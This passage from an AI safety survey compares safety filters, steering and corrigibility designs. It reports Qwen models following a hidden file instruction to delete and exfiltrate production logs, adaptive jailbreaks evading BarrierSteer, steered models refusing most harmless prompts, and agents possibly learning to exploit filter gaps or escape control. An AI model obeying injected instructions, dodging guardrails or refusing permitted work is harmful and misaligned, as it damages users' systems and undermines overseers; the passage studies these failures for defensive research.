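of the estimates, for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. With n = 4,000, k = 3, R = 96 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.068. A result that never occurred in 4,000 tries may then still have a probability of up to β/2, or 3.4%. If an action has too few observations, the calculation allows any probabilities at all.

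The computer then works backwards from the end of the task. Let Vₖ(s) be the highest possible probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within k more calls. It is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 after HALT. Elsewhere,

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted actions a and allowed probabilities q of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

This calculation assumes that the controller always picks the most dangerous action the filter permits, whereas a safety policy picks the safest. No real model can do worse, whatever its memory or goals, so the limit on risk still holds if the model is replaced. To build the filter, the computer removes permitted actions until the limit is within the designer's risk budget.

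The proof assumes that HALT is always safe and that the environment responds in the same way to every model. It also assumes that the designer has listed every possible result of each action, and that the yes-or-no facts capture everything in the transcript that affects what happens next.

On a small grid with known probabilities, Baheri and Wei built 100 filters for each of two log sizes, each from a separate set of logs. The true worst-case risk stayed below the calculated limit every time. In the file system, the logs came from a careful agent and contained no harmful sequences. A filter that treated unseen results as impossible had a certified risk of zero, but an adversary still caused harm in every episode. The robust filter stopped the adversary while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs.

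They then placed open-weight Qwen2.5 models behind this filter. Each controller ran 150 episodes, 39 of which included a file with a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and send them out.

| Controller | Unsafe without filter | Unsafe with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
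| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the 1,050 filtered episodes ended unsafely, including those from three further runs with more random outputs. Without the filter, the largest model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of 39 attacks. With the filter on, it blocked every deletion the model attempted in response to that instruction, although it had no means of recognising an attack. The 3-billion-parameter model did better with the filter because the software let it try again after a blocked call, and it then went back for the confirmation it had skipped.

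The assumption about the yes-or-no facts is the weakest part of the guarantee. Baheri and Wei tested whether earlier states still affected the results and found no sign of it. When they deliberately left out the confirmation fact, the test detected the omission. But they stress that such a test can only show that a list of facts is incomplete, not prove that it is complete. If the true probabilities can vary by η with the rest of the transcript, the risk limit rises by up to Tη/2 over T calls. With ten calls and η = 0.08, the increase can reach 0.4, which is eight times the risk budget of 0.05 in the file system test.

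The limit also covers only the harms the designer listed. An authorised write counts as safe here even if the agent writes malicious code.

### Steering a model's hidden state

Tran and colleagues train classifiers to distinguish hidden states during safe answers from those during unsafe answers. BarrierSteer uses these classifiers as control barrier functions. At each token, if the hidden state breaks the barrier condition, BarrierSteer uses a formula to make the smallest correction that restores the condition. The table shows percentages without and with BarrierSteer.

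| Model | Standard attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

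BarrierSteer stopped nearly all the standard attacks, which used the same methods as the training data but asked for different kinds of harm. It was much less consistent against the adaptive attack, which was not in the training data. It also cut the smallest model's maths score by about half, and steering a tenth as strongly did not restore it. With steering at 100 times the usual strength, adaptive attacks on that model succeeded only 3% of the time, but the model refused 77% of harmless prompts.

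Designers can combine barriers trained separately. On a test covering 14 kinds of risk, a single barrier reduced harmful answers from 22.8% to 4.7% on average, and all 14 together reduced them to 0.9%. However, the mathematical guarantee applies to the hidden state, and it extends to the text only if the classifiers have learned the right boundary.

### Stating the failure set in words

ReGuard must be retrained whenever the failure set changes. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for robot arms that takes its failure set from a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter extends the latent safety filters that robotics researchers use with camera images.

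In a simulated grasping task, the filter reduced collisions with the named objects from 76% to 46% of episodes, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. With a separate filter for each object, collisions occurred in 56% of episodes and the task succeeded in 54%. In trials designed to bring the arm into contact with an object, it touched unnamed objects 74% of the time and named ones 26% of the time, so naming an object in the sentence changed what the filter prevented. With unfamiliar objects, the arm still hit the named one in 52% of trials.

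Tabbara and colleagues also asked eleven vision-language models, which take both images and text, to recognise failures in pictures. The model with the highest overall accuracy caught only 56.4% of the failures, so the researchers used the simulator to measure them instead. Although anyone can now type a safety rule for a robot, the robot still needs a reliable way to detect when it has broken that rule.

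### Ranking safety above the task

Some alignment researchers want to build the priority of safety into the agent's own objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, does this for corrigibility, the property of accepting correction and shutdown. The agent has five scores, in this order of priority:

1. waiting for a person's approval before acting
2. keeping the off switch working
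3. telling the truth
4. avoiding side effects and irreversible changes
5. doing the task

The agent maximises a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart to enforce the ranking. Suppose the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first term from +7 to −7 but adds at most 2 in task reward. Nayebi proves that, in a single round, every optimal agent waits for approval, tells the truth and leaves the switch alone.

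Nayebi contrasts this ranked objective with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which merges all norms into one learned score, so enough task reward might outweigh obedience. But the ranked objective is also a single sum. In practice it produces a single policy with fixed penalties, much like the Minmax penalty, and the separation comes from learning and checking five scores individually.

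The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. In the 2025 paper, it requires each of three safety gaps to exceed

2γM / (1 − γ),

where M is the sum of the weights, with the last multiplied by the largest task score. One of the gaps is smaller than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, and a reward two steps away then counts for about 1% of its value. Larger weights do not help, because M grows with them. The bound on the chance of failure also multiplies the learning errors by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of rounds, about 1.1 billion for ten rounds at γ = 0.1. An agent that plans ahead is outside this theorem.

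The design also depends on people, since an agent that always waits for approval is only as useful as the person who answers. Nayebi proves that a corrigible agent can still do more harm than good. The proof of net benefit assumes that the person stops the agent whenever its action would be worse than shutdown.

A revised version from February 2026 describes the work as "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", a simple model of an agent that a person can turn off. Nayebi suggests ways to compute the five scores on existing language models, but supports the argument with proofs rather than tests on such models. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) instead converts an ordinary goal into one under which the agent accepts changes. One step at a time, the agent pursues the reward it predicts it would get if it could block changes without losing any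 reward, so it gains nothing by blocking them. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models that received the goal as a prompt.

### A predictor without goals as a guardrail

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose keeping the safety judgement outside the agent, in a system they call Scientist AI. This system builds explanations of the world and estimates the probability that a statement is true. It has no goals and keeps no memory between questions. They argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has intelligence, goals and means of acting, so one without goals could be very capable and still safe.

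As a guardrail, the predictor considers all plausible readings of a safety rule and estimates the probability that a proposed action violates at least one. The system blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose an agent must not "damage customer records" and proposes moving old records to an archive that staff cannot search. If there is a 90% chance that the rule covers only deletion and a 10% chance that it also covers making records unsearchable, averaging over the readings gives a 10% risk of violation. The guardrail's estimate is close to 100%, provided that it counts the broader reading as plausible, because the move would almost certainly violate that reading.

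This resembles the safety-first design, because the monitor's training includes no task reward. But the proposal's fallbacks are much weaker. The system can reject the action, ask a person or switch to a simpler AI, and none of these is safe in every situation.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) object to external filters in general in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. In other constructed cases, even a filter with more computing time than the model cannot recognise harmful outputs. Bengio and colleagues require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent, but Ball and colleagues reply that there would then be little reason to use the untrusted agent.

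The theorems show that no external filter works for every possible model, and Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proofs may be contrived. A filter can also avoid the problem by restricting actions instead of interpreting text. The file-system filter blocked the malicious deletions without reading the instruction that caused them. This approach works only where the designer can list the dangerous actions.

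LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing Scientist AI, published a formal safety case for the predictor in 2026. LawZero says the case covers the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals, but not deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that contain the predictor. The Logic reports that LawZero's immediate aim is a guardrail for existing models. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends combining the predictor's estimates with other, partly independent controls.

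### Harm that depends on other people

Unlike a wall in a robot's path, people react to text, so the safety of an answer depends partly on who reads it. The same chemistry lesson may help a student and a poisoner, and a safe set computed from the text alone cannot separate the two cases. The designer could include the reader in the system, as the ReGuard test included a simulated driver. But if the designer assumes that readers may do anything, the filter would block almost every useful answer because it could lead to harm, just as allowing for unlimited gusts would keep a drone on the ground. If the designer instead accepts a small probability of harm, safety is no longer separate from the task, as with the delivery robot's two shortcuts.

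Researchers could test the reply by training a filter with simulated readers and then measuring outcomes with real readers whose aims and knowledge differ. If the filter worked only for readers like those in training, it would not be ready for public use.

### When stopping causes harm

Baheri and Wei assume that an agent can always stop safely, while Pandya and colleagues start from cases where it cannot. Both are right about their own examples. A file manager that stops before deleting anything does no harm, but one that stops halfway through moving a database may leave customers without service. Designers can group the steps of such a move into a single action that the software either completes or reverses, or train a recovery policy to finish the move.

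Engineers can check the assumption by running an agent on copies of real systems, halting it after each call in turn, and recording the damage. The states where halting does harm are the ones that need a recovery policy.

### Failures that a capable agent finds

A more capable agent is better at finding unforeseen ways to earn reward, and some of these may cause harms that the designer left out of the failure set. In the BarrierSteer results, standard attacks on Gemma-2-9B never succeeded but adaptive attacks succeeded about half the time, which shows how much a determined search can matter. The certificate for tool calls protects against listed failures however thorough the search, but not against unlisted ones.

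This problem affects a single policy too, because its penalties cover only the harms that someone thought of. But engineers can add a newly discovered failure to a separate filter without retraining the agent. They must discover the failure first, though, and that may be too late if it has already caused irreversible harm.

The agents in the ReGuard and tool-call tests were small models, so the results are weak evidence about stronger ones. A better test would put models of increasing ability behind the same filter and reward them for completing difficult tasks. Reviewers who had not seen the list of failures would judge the outcomes. If unlisted harms became more common as the models improved, a fixed list would not be enough.

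The models in these experiments had also learned their skills before researchers added the filter. As in the touchdown game, training with the filter might reduce blocked actions and improve performance. It might also teach an agent to exploit the filter's gaps, so researchers should measure unlisted harms before and after training.
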